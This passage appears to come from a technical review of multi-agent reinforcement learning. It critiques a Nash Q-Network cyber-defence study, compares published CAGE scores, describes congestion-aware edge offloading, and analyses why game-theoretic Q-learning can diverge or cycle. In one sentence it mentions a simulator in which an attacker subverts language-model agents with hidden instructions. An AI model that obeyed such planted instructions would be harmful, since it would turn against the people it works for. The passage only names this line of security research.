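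The policy networks also let each player act on its own observation alone, but the equilibrium strategy in the third step depends on both players' observations. Suppose the attacker is on machine A or machine B with equal probability, and only the attacker knows which. The defender loses 1 in total if it restores the right machine, 11 if it restores the wrong one, and 2 if it analyses first and then restores the right one. The critic receives the attacker's observation, so in its equilibrium the defender always restores the right machine without analysing first. The defender's policy network receives the same input in both cases, so it learns to restore each machine half the time. The defender then loses 6 on average, three times as much as if it analysed first.

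The trained defender often used Analyse, perhaps because the action carries no penalty and many actions are equally good when no machine needs restoring. But a policy trained this way isn't necessarily an equilibrium of the game in which each player sees only its own observation.

Under the zero-sum assumption, restoring a machine lowers the defender's reward by 1 and raises the attacker's by 1. The attacker may therefore learn to provoke unnecessary restores, which a real intruder might not care about.

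### What the evaluation measured

Xie and colleagues trained the defender for 1,000 epochs, then tested it against B-line, a scripted attacker that is given the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. The test ran for 200 epochs of 64 games, with 1,000 steps per game. The defender's final mean reward was −5,662.69, with a standard deviation of 4,349.63.

On average, 107.1 Impact actions succeeded per game, with none in the best game and 539 in the worst. The paper interprets the rising count as a sign that the defender was becoming more effective. But its formula counts the attacker's successes, each of which takes 10 points from the defender under the original rules. The count is also a running total, which can't fall, so its rise doesn't show a trend. The nearly straight line means that the attacker kept succeeding at a steady rate, about once every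 nine steps.

The paper's account of the defender's tactics has a similar problem. It says the defender shifted from decoys to Restore and Analyse as training progressed, but the plotted times run from step 0 to step 999 of a game, so the defender apparently sets up decoys early in each game and then turns to finding and removing the attacker. Kiely and colleagues saw something similar in one of the best competition entries, which used decoys less and removed intruders more in longer games.

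During training, the defender's rewards rose and clustered near zero. If it was playing the attacker that trained alongside it, as the algorithm implies, that attacker did much less damage than B-line. In a zero-sum equilibrium, no attacker can do more damage to the defender than the equilibrium attacker does, so the trained pair was probably far from equilibrium. However, Xie and colleagues give no final training reward to compare with the test score, and they didn't test exploitability by training a new attacker against the frozen defender.

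They conclude that their policies "consistently outperform heuristic agent baseline", but report no scores for any baseline.

### How other defenders score

Published scores from the competition give a rough idea of what counts as a good result. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) lists four reference defenders. The table adds CARDIFF, which won the competition, and BF-PPO, which estimates the network's hidden state before each move and comes from *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*. Competition games lasted at most 100 steps, so the last column assumes that each defender keeps losing points at the rate implied by the difference between its 50-step and 100-step scores.

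| Defender, against B-line | Score over 100 steps | Estimate for 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | −1,134 | −12,900 |
| Acts at random | −727 | −7,560 |
| Only restores machines | −184 | −1,830 |
| PPO baseline | −30.2 | −305 |
| CARDIFF | −13.8 | −146 |
| BF-PPO | −12.8 | −131 |
| Nash Q-Network | | −5,663 (measured) |

By this estimate, the Nash Q-Network does somewhat better than random actions, but loses three times as many points as a simple rule that only restores machines. Game length is unlikely to explain the gap, because the restoring rule loses between 1.8 and 2 points a step whether a game lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps.

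The version of the simulator may explain part of this. Xie and colleagues used a "further developed version" of CybORG, and their numbers don't fit the original rules well. At 10 points each, 107 Impacts account for 1,071 of the 5,663 points lost, which leaves about 4.6 points a step from other causes. Against a defender that does nothing, B-line's late damage is about 13.1 points a step: 10 for an Impact and 3.1 for the machines it holds. Even if the Nash defender had restored a machine at every step to no effect, it would have lost only about 4.1 points a step under the original rules, besides the Impacts. The new version probably scores games differently, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

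Even within the original scenario, software errors can affect scores. *CybORG++* (2024) lists several bugs in the CAGE 2 simulator, including one that treats one type of decoy as another. In the latest challenge in the series, CAGE 4, several defenders learn together. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), its official script fixes the simulator's random numbers but not those used to choose the defenders' actions. Each published score is therefore one draw from a distribution whose standard deviation per game runs from tens to hundreds of points.

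A defender that scores well against B-line can do worse when the network or the attacker changes. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) tested CARDIFF on networks with randomly changed layouts, and its average score fell from about −14 to −429, which is worse than the restoring rule's score on the original layout. A defender that searched ahead for 30 seconds before each move stayed at about −13, but its search needed a simulator. Wolk and colleagues tested their defenders against an unfamiliar attacker, and overall performance dropped even though the new attacker was less efficient than those used in training.

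An equilibrium defender should have an advantage here because it limits the damage any attacker can do. That might justify scoring a few points lower against B-line. But a test against B-line alone can't show whether the Nash Q-Network has this advantage.

### Many devices sharing one server

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) examines what happens as agents join a system. In its model, battery-powered devices regularly have to process new data. At each step, a device can process its data itself, which drains the battery, or offload the data to a shared server, which uses no energy but takes longer when other devices offload too. It can also wait, but its penalty grows as its last processed data get older.

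The devices affect one another only through this congestion, so one device's choices never change another's battery or data. If $n$ devices offload at once, each receives a penalty $d(n)$, which is zero when $n = 1$. Each device has 15 possible data ages, 16 battery levels and three actions, so its own table needs only 720 entries. A joint table for ten devices would need about $4 \times 10^{28}$.

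Fox and colleagues' method, DCC, gives each device $i$ a cap $\theta_i$ on how often it may offload. The device then assumes that the others offload as often as their caps allow, and replaces the actual penalty with

$$d\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \theta_j\Big).$$

If ten devices each have a cap of 0.2 and $d(n) = n - 1$, each expects 1.8 others to offload and counts the penalty as 1.8. With the caps fixed, every device faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Three processes run at different speeds:

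1. Each device learns a policy, paying an extra charge $\lambda_i$ whenever it offloads.
2. More slowly, the charge rises if the device exceeds its cap and falls if it stays below.
3. More slowly still, the devices adjust their caps to reduce the total cost. This is the only time they need to communicate.

The approximation is exact on average when the penalty is linear. With $d(n) = (n-1)^2$, the ten devices would calculate the penalty as $1.8^2 = 3.24$. If they offload independently, the true average penalty is 4.68, because squaring gives extra weight to the times when many devices offload at once. DCC would underestimate the congestion penalty by about 31%.

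### Results with up to 50 devices

Fox and colleagues compared DCC with independent Q-learning and MAPPO on systems of 10, 20 and 50 devices, averaging over 15 randomly generated environments. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO in which a central critic guides all the devices during training. Each method had the same number of learning steps, about 1.6 million.

DCC had lower costs than independent Q-learning at every system size. MAPPO was competitive in small systems but got much worse as devices were added. Given about six times as much training, it nearly matched DCC with ten devices. A single network that made all the system's decisions did reasonably well with ten devices, but with twenty its cost was about 15 times that of never offloading.

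Independent Q-learning quickly settled on offloading too often. In the larger systems, it did worse than a rule that never offloads. This helps DCC in the comparison, because DCC starts with all its caps at zero, which means it never offloads at first. DCC also uses the formula for the congestion penalty, while independent learners have to infer congestion from noisy costs.

DCC can use neural networks, but in these tests each device learned with a Q-table. The two methods that scaled badly used neural networks and a central view of the system. The improvement therefore came from splitting the problem into small parts, which was possible because the devices interact only through congestion. In a network where one node's packets fill another node's queue, the problem wouldn't split this way. Fox and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept on toy models.

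### Why the caps don't give a Nash equilibrium

DCC minimizes the total cost, which can require a device to act against its own interest. Suppose a device saves 5 by offloading alone, and each other device that offloads at the same time reduces this by 1. If ten devices each offload with probability $p$, each saves $p(5 - 9p)$ on average. The group saves most at $p = 5/18$ (about 0.28), where each device saves 0.69. But a device that ignored its cap and always offloaded would save 2.5. When all devices offload with the same probability, the only Nash equilibrium is $p = 5/9$, where congestion reduces the average saving to zero.

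Fox and colleagues prove more generally that loosening a device's own cap never raises that device's cost and never lowers any other device's. The caps therefore work only if someone enforces them, which is easy when one company owns all the devices but harder when the owners are rivals.

Total cost does not measure how close a system is to a Nash equilibrium, and the independent learners' heavier offloading might even be closer to one than lighter offloading would be. In the larger systems, however, they had not reached an equilibrium. A device that never offloads incurs no congestion penalty, whatever the others do, so at any equilibrium every device must do at least as well as it would by never offloading. The independent learners did worse than that on average, so at least some of them could have gained by no longer offloading.

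### Other tests on networks

The next table compares these tests with others from 2025 and 2026. "Equilibrium step" means the method solves a game between the agents during learning.

| Test | Simulated system | Learning agents | Equilibrium step | Compared with | Distance from equilibrium measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues | Cyber defence | 2 | Yes, at each sampled state | No reported scores | No |
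| *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* | Cyber defence | 1, against scripted attackers | No | CARDIFF | No |
| Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* | Cyber defence | 2 | Yes, between whole policies | Three other ways to choose simulations | Yes |
| Fox and colleagues | Edge offloading | 10 to 50 | No | Independent Q-learning, MAPPO | No |
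| Iradukunda and colleagues | Wireless power | 1 base station | No | Simple rules, a Q-table and other learners | No |

Only the first test uses Nash Q-learning. The wireless test has only one agent, so there are no separate interests to balance. Like the first test, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (2025) combines deep Q-learning with a Nash operator, following Casgrain and colleagues, but its agents trade emissions credits in a market. Iradukunda and colleagues note that studies of deep learning for wireless networks often report gains over simple rules, but do not consistently report confidence intervals, variation between training runs or comparisons with other learners.

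The test that does measure exploitability uses PSRO, which builds up a collection of policies for each player. It runs on two simulators. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) models attackers and defenders with different goals. The other simulator, which is new, models an attacker who tries to subvert a network of language-model agents with hidden instructions. Solving a matrix game between policies takes milliseconds, but filling in the matrix is slow because every payoff requires many runs of the simulator.

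Lanier and colleagues reduce this work by simulating only the payoffs that are likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the rest with small neural networks. Suppose each player has 20 policies and its equilibrium strategy uses two of them. The defender's possible gain from switching policies depends only on its payoffs against the attacker's two, and the same holds for the attacker. So only 76 of the 400 pairs of policies need accurate payoffs. These 76 aren't known in advance, so the method estimates which they are as it runs, and it simulates some pairs at random in case the estimate is wrong.

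This approach found the least exploitable strategies on both simulators when the simulation budget was smallest. But its exploitability measure covers only switches to other policies in the collection, so an attacker trained specifically against the final defender might do more damage.

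## Why can training still be unstable?

Xie and colleagues avoided equilibrium targets because these targets can be volatile early in training. Some of this volatility comes from the equilibrium step and would remain even with a perfect table. Function approximation is a separate source of instability and can make even single-agent Q-learning diverge.

### Small errors can cause large jumps

In a zero-sum stage game, a small payoff error can cause only a small error in the value. Suppose two payoff matrices $Q$ and $\hat{Q}$ differ by at most $d$ in any entry and have values $v$ and $\hat{v}$. If $x$ is agent 1's equilibrium strategy for $Q$, then

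$$\hat{v} \;\ge\; \min_b \sum_a x_a\hat{Q}(a,b) \;\ge\; \min_b \sum_a x_a Q(a,b) - d \;=\; v - d.$$

Swapping the two matrices gives $v \ge \hat{v} - d$, so the values differ by at most $d$.

Discounting reduces this difference to $\gamma d$, so repeated updates bring any two sets of values together. Shapley used this contraction in 1953 to show that zero-sum stochastic games have a value. Van der Wal's *Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1981) extended the argument to games with infinitely many states.

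The argument fails in general-sum games. Suppose agent 2 is a relay that can forward agent 1's packets (action L) or drop them (action R). Agent 1 has no choice of action, and it earns 1 under L and 0 under R. The relay earns $\varepsilon$ under L and 0 under R. It forwards the packets if $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and drops them if $\varepsilon = -0.001$, so this small change in the relay's payoff lowers agent 1's value from 1 to 0.

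A change of 0.002 in one entry therefore changes agent 1's value by 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, agent 1's update target changes by 0.9, which is 450 times the change in the entry. This ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so the update isn't a contraction. A rule for choosing among equilibria can't prevent this jump, because each of the two games has only one equilibrium.

The example also shows why Hu and Wellman's theorem needs every stage game to meet the same condition. L is a global optimum when $\varepsilon$ is positive, and R is a saddle point when it is negative. Each game meets one of the conditions, but a learner that moves between the games can still jump between L and R. *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* (Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida, 2023) similarly notes that there is no easily identified contraction outside special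 cases such as zero-sum, symmetric and cooperative games.

Noise makes such jumps frequent. Suppose the true $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and its estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The solver then picks R in about 46% of updates, and agent 1's targets average 0.54 instead of 1. A table can eventually average the noise away, but a neural network may have a permanent error at some states because it fits all states with the same weights. If that error makes the estimate of $\varepsilon$ negative, agent 1's value stays wrong by 1 no matter how long training continues.

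Smoother strategies would remove the jump. Suppose the relay forwards packets with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\varepsilon})$. If no entry changes by more than $d$, agent 1's value changes by at most $d(1+\beta/2)$, so the update is a contraction when $\gamma(1+\beta/2) < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta$ must be below about 0.22. But this much smoothing makes the strategies almost random. The relay would forward packets at most 56% of the time even if forwarding earned it a full point more than dropping them.

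### Updates can use different equilibria

Even when the payoffs are exact, a stage game may have several equilibria with different values. Suppose two nodes each earn 2 if they both choose channel A, 1 if they both choose channel B, and nothing if they choose different channels. Both choosing A is one equilibrium, and both choosing B is another. In a third, each node picks A a third of the time and earns 2/3 on average. The Nash operator could therefore return 2, 1 or 2/3.

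The equilibrium a solver finds can depend on where it starts. In this game, the Lemke-Howson algorithm finds the first equilibrium if it starts with channel A and the second if it starts with channel B. If the two nodes' programs start with different channels, one node bootstraps from 2 and the other from 1, even though their tables are identical.

A single solver can also switch equilibria between updates. If the nodes play this game at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the three equilibria have long-run values of 20, 10 and about 6.7. A solver that returns the first equilibrium in half the updates and the second in the other half pushes the estimated value towards 15, which is not the value of any stationary Nash equilibrium of this game.

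Medhin and colleagues describe a related problem in which strategies come to depend on a state that does not affect the payoffs. For example, the two nodes might learn to use channel A when a status light is on and channel B when it is off. Medhin and colleagues also warn that the Lemke-Howson algorithm can fail when payoffs tie. If the Q-tables start at zero, every payoff ties in the first stage games, so the program needs a rule for breaking ties.

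A shared selection rule fixes the disagreement, but when two equilibria are nearly tied, a small error can still change which one the rule selects, as in the earlier channel game.

### Correct Q-values may not determine the strategies

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, presented by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in 2005, showed that agents can know the correct Q-values and still not know how to play. Pérolat and colleagues cited this result when they gave NashNetwork separate strategy networks.

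Their example has two players and two states. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. "Keep" leaves the game in the same state and "send" moves it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4, and these are the rewards, player 1's first:

| | Keep | Send |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 (player 1 chooses) | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2 (player 2 chooses) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best by sending too. Player 1 then does better by keeping, which makes keeping better for player 2 as well, and then player 1 does better by sending again. In the only stationary equilibrium, both players choose randomly, with player 1 sending with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. This is surprising because the players never move at the same time and neither has anything to hide.

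At this equilibrium, the Q-values are:

| | Keep | Send |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 (player 1 chooses) | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| State 2 (player 2 chooses) | 7, 4 | 3, 4 |

In state 1, player 1 expects 4 from either action, so every probability of sending looks equally good to it. Player 2 has the same problem in state 2. But the equilibrium depends on the exact probabilities, because each player's choice has to keep the other indifferent.

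Raising player 2's two zero rewards to 0.25 changes the game slightly. The equilibrium Q-values stay exactly the same, but player 1 must now send half the time. If it still sent two thirds of the time, player 2 would do best by always sending, which would earn it 4.67 from state 2 instead of 4. Player 1 would then prefer to keep.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium. A larger neural network can't solve this problem, because even one that learned the Q-values perfectly would output the same eight numbers for both games, and no rule could turn those numbers into the right strategy for each game.

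### Cyclic policies and other solutions

One solution is to let the strategies change over time. In the original example, if the values start at zero and the program repeatedly solves the stage games, the chosen actions settle into a cycle of five steps. Played in reverse order, they give this policy:

| Phase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 in state 1 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Send | Send |
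| Player 2 in state 2 | Keep | Keep | Send | Send | Keep |

After phase 5, the players return to phase 1. Neither can gain by deviating at any point, so this is what Zinkevich and colleagues call a cyclic equilibrium. Player 1 expects between 5.2 and 6.8 from state 1, depending on the phase, compared with 4 at the stationary equilibrium. The players need a shared clock to know which phase they are in.

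In tests on random games, Zinkevich and colleagues found such cycles much more reliably than stationary equilibria. When players took turns, value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of games. When they moved at the same time, a version that chose the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of games. In 26% of the largest of these games, none of the methods they tried found a stationary equilibrium. But these were small games with known rules, so the tests don't show how well a neural network would learn a cycle from noisy data.

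Correlated equilibria don't help in this example. The players take turns, so correlated-Q makes the same updates as Nash Q-learning.

Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that the agents instead store state values alongside the Q-values. In the original game, state 1 is worth 16/3 to player 2. If player 1 sends with probability $p$, that value must equal $4(1-p)+6p$, which gives $p = 2/3$. In the altered game, the state is worth 5, so $p = 1/2$. NashNetwork learns the probabilities directly.

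Medhin and colleagues avoid solving stage games by having each player learn values only for its own actions and play a strategy that is best according to those values. They report a proof that this method converges to a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player game, and a version with neural networks gave results comparable to published ones on a grid game and a small poker game. The general claim deserves caution because action values don't always determine the equilibrium strategy. In the example by Zinkevich and colleagues, player 1's two action values are equal at equilibrium, so any probability of sending is optimal according to those values. Medhin and colleagues acknowledge that their update has no mechanism to make the two strategies form an equilibrium together.

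### Approximate values can grow without limit

Function approximation can cause a more basic failure, even with a single agent. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads to itself. All rewards are zero, so both states have a true value of zero.

Suppose an approximation has a single weight $\theta$ and estimates the states' values as $\theta$ and $2\theta$. It can represent the correct values exactly by setting $\theta = 0$. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for state 1 is $0.99 \times 2\theta = 1.98\theta$, so an update there gives

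$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha(1.98\theta - \theta) = (1 + 0.98\alpha)\,\theta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, each such update increases $\theta$ by 9.8%, so a hundred of them multiply it by about 11,500. The growth continues because raising the estimate for state 1 also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target for state 1.

Updates from state 2 shrink $\theta$, but only by a factor of $1 - 0.04\alpha$. Training is therefore stable only if more than 96% of the data come from state 2. An agent that simply follows the process easily meets this requirement because it soon reaches state 2 and stays there, but a data set with equal amounts from each state does not.

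This failure needs three ingredients, which researchers call the deadly triad:

- Function approximation links the two estimates. In a table, each state would have its own entry.
- Bootstrapping bases the target on another estimate. If the targets were the actual rewards, they would all be zero.
- Off-policy data come from a different mix of states than the current policy would visit.

In 1995, Leemon Baird published a well-known example in which the weights grow without limit even though the approximation can represent the correct values exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* reports that the same effect appeared in experiments with neural networks in 2021. Deep versions of Nash Q-learning also have this problem, since a single-agent task is a special case of a stochastic game.

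### Bounded errors can still be large

Even when the values don't diverge, bootstrapping magnifies approximation errors, just as it magnifies solver errors in NASH_DQN. An error of at most $\delta$ in each round of updates can accumulate to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The strategies can be even further from equilibrium. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) gives a bound for zero-sum games. If one more exact update would change no state's value by more than $\psi$, neither player can gain more than $2\gamma\psi/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating from the resulting strategies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $198\,\psi$. So a network that nearly matches its own targets can still produce strategies that an opponent can exploit.

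### What target networks and replay do

NASH_DQN uses target networks and replay buffers, which make training steadier but don't guarantee that it converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them "practical stabilization mechanisms, not mathematical magic".

In the two-state example, training can diverge even with a target network. Suppose half the data come from each state and the network fits its targets fully before each copy. Both targets are $1.98\theta^-$, where $\theta^-$ is the old weight, and the best fit is $\theta = 1.188\,\theta^-$, so each copy increases the weight by almost 19%. Training is stable only if more than 96% of the data come from state 2, the same threshold as without a target network.

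A replay buffer can make the data more off-policy, because it contains transitions from older strategies. Training only on current data avoids this, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the network then influences the data it is trained on next. If it undervalues part of the system, the agents may rarely go there and never correct the mistake.

Limiting the value estimates can guarantee stability. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a form of linear Q-learning that combines a target network with truncation, which cuts off estimates outside the possible range. The number of samples it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the guarantee still allows for additional approximation error.

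That error can be large. In the two-state example, suppose we know only that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 100. If half the data come from each state, truncating the estimates at 100 stabilizes training, and the weight stops growing at 59.4. But the estimates are then 59.4 for state 1 and 100 for state 2, while the true value of both states is zero.

Residual-gradient methods adjust the estimates on both sides of the update. In the example, this moves $\theta$ towards zero. NashNetwork uses the same idea, so random transitions can bias its training.

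### Evaluating strategies for too long can cause cycles

Training can also fail in a zero-sum game with exact values and no neural network. The usual Nash Q-learning target assumes that the players will be at equilibrium in the next stage game. In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed another approach, a version of policy iteration, which is a standard method for single-agent problems. Their method finds the players' equilibrium strategies for the current values, calculates what the players would earn by using those strategies forever, and then solves the stage games again.

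Van der Wal showed that it can cycle forever. In his example, player 2 pays player 1 a reward each round, and the game then continues with a certain probability:

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: first action | Pays 3, continues with probability 3/4 | Pays 6, continues with probability 1/4 |
| Player 1: second action | Pays 2, continues with probability 3/4 | Pays 1, continues with probability 3/4 |

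If the future is worth $v$ to player 1, the stage game's payoffs are $3+\tfrac34v$ and $6+\tfrac14v$ in the first row, and $2+\tfrac34v$ and $1+\tfrac34v$ in the second. Starting from $v = 0$, the method proceeds like this:

| Assumed future value | Equilibrium of the stage game | Value if both repeat it forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Both choose their first action | $3/(1-\tfrac34) = 12$ |
| 12 | Both choose their second action | $1/(1-\tfrac34) = 4$ |
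| 4 | Both choose their first action | 12 |

The values then alternate between 12 and 4, but the correct value is 8. At equilibrium, player 1 uses its first action and player 2 its second. Player 2 loses more in each round, but the game usually ends sooner.

The estimate of 12 is too high because it assumes that player 2 will never react to a long game with large losses. In a single-agent problem, policy iteration can't cycle like this, because each new policy is at least as good as the last. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) explains that this argument fails in games because one player maximizes the value while the other minimizes it, so the value can rise or fall.

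Solving a new stage game after every update avoids the problem. The values are then 3, 5.25, 6.94, 7.73 and 7.93, and they continue towards 8. The outcome depends on how long the players evaluate fixed strategies between solutions. In this example, starting from zero, the values still converge to 8 with up to six evaluation steps per solution, but they cycle with seven or more. The Nash Q-Network also evaluates current policies before improving them, so the amount of training its critic gets between policy changes could affect whether it cycles. Xie and colleagues' results don't show whether such cycling occurred.

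### How to stop the cycle

An older method, by Hoffman and Karp, fixes only one player's strategy and lets the other find its best response. In van der Wal's example, the value goes from 0 to 12 and then directly to 8. But every round requires solving a complete single-agent problem. To avoid this work, *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (2021) proposes a design based on the players choosing in turn. Winnicki and Srikant say this design converges but requires more storage.

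Their own remedy is to look further ahead. Before choosing strategies to evaluate, the program solves the stage games several times, feeding each solution into the next. Convergence is guaranteed if

$$\gamma^{H-1} + 2(1+\gamma^m)\frac{\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma} < 1,$$

where $H$ is the number of rounds of lookahead and $m$ the number of evaluation steps. Even with many evaluation steps, this requires 30 rounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 529 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The condition may be stricter than necessary. In van der Wal's example, three rounds are enough to reach the right answer, but the condition requires nine.

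Another idea is to move only part of the way towards the new values. Filar and Tolwinski published such a method in 1991 with a proof that it always converges, but Badger and colleagues found a three-state game in which it gets stuck. The method searches for a step that reduces the error by a required amount, but at some points no such step exists, so the search never ends.

Before accepting a proposed set of values, Badger and colleagues' replacement, RCPI, measures how much one more stage-game update would change them. It keeps the proposal if this change is small enough compared with the change the same update would make to the old values. Otherwise, it corrects the proposal with further updates or falls back on an ordinary update from the old values. In van der Wal's example, the simplest version accepts 12, rejects 4, falls back to 10 and then reaches 8. It takes one extra step if it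 breaks a tie the wrong way.

On games with 200 to 1,000 states, RCPI's median running time was 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method was just as fast on these games, so it doesn't always cycle. But it got stuck in a cycle on a set of inventory problems with an adversarial environment, where RCPI converged. All these tests used known rules and exact calculations. Badger and colleagues leave open how their results relate to agents that learn by playing.

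The table lists the five causes of instability and their known remedies.

| Cause | Setting affected | Known remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium values jump after small payoff errors | General-sum games | Smoother strategies, which may be far from equilibrium |
| Updates use different equilibria | Games whose equilibria have different values | One selection rule for all agents, though near-ties remain a problem |
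| Q-values don't determine the strategies | General-sum games that need randomised stationary strategies | Cyclic policies, or learning strategies or state values as well |
| Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data combine | Any game, and single-agent learning | On-policy data, or target networks with truncation, which may leave large errors |
| Players evaluate fixed strategies for too long | Games, including two-player zero-sum ones | For zero-sum games: fewer evaluation steps, lookahead, or RCPI's check on each proposal |
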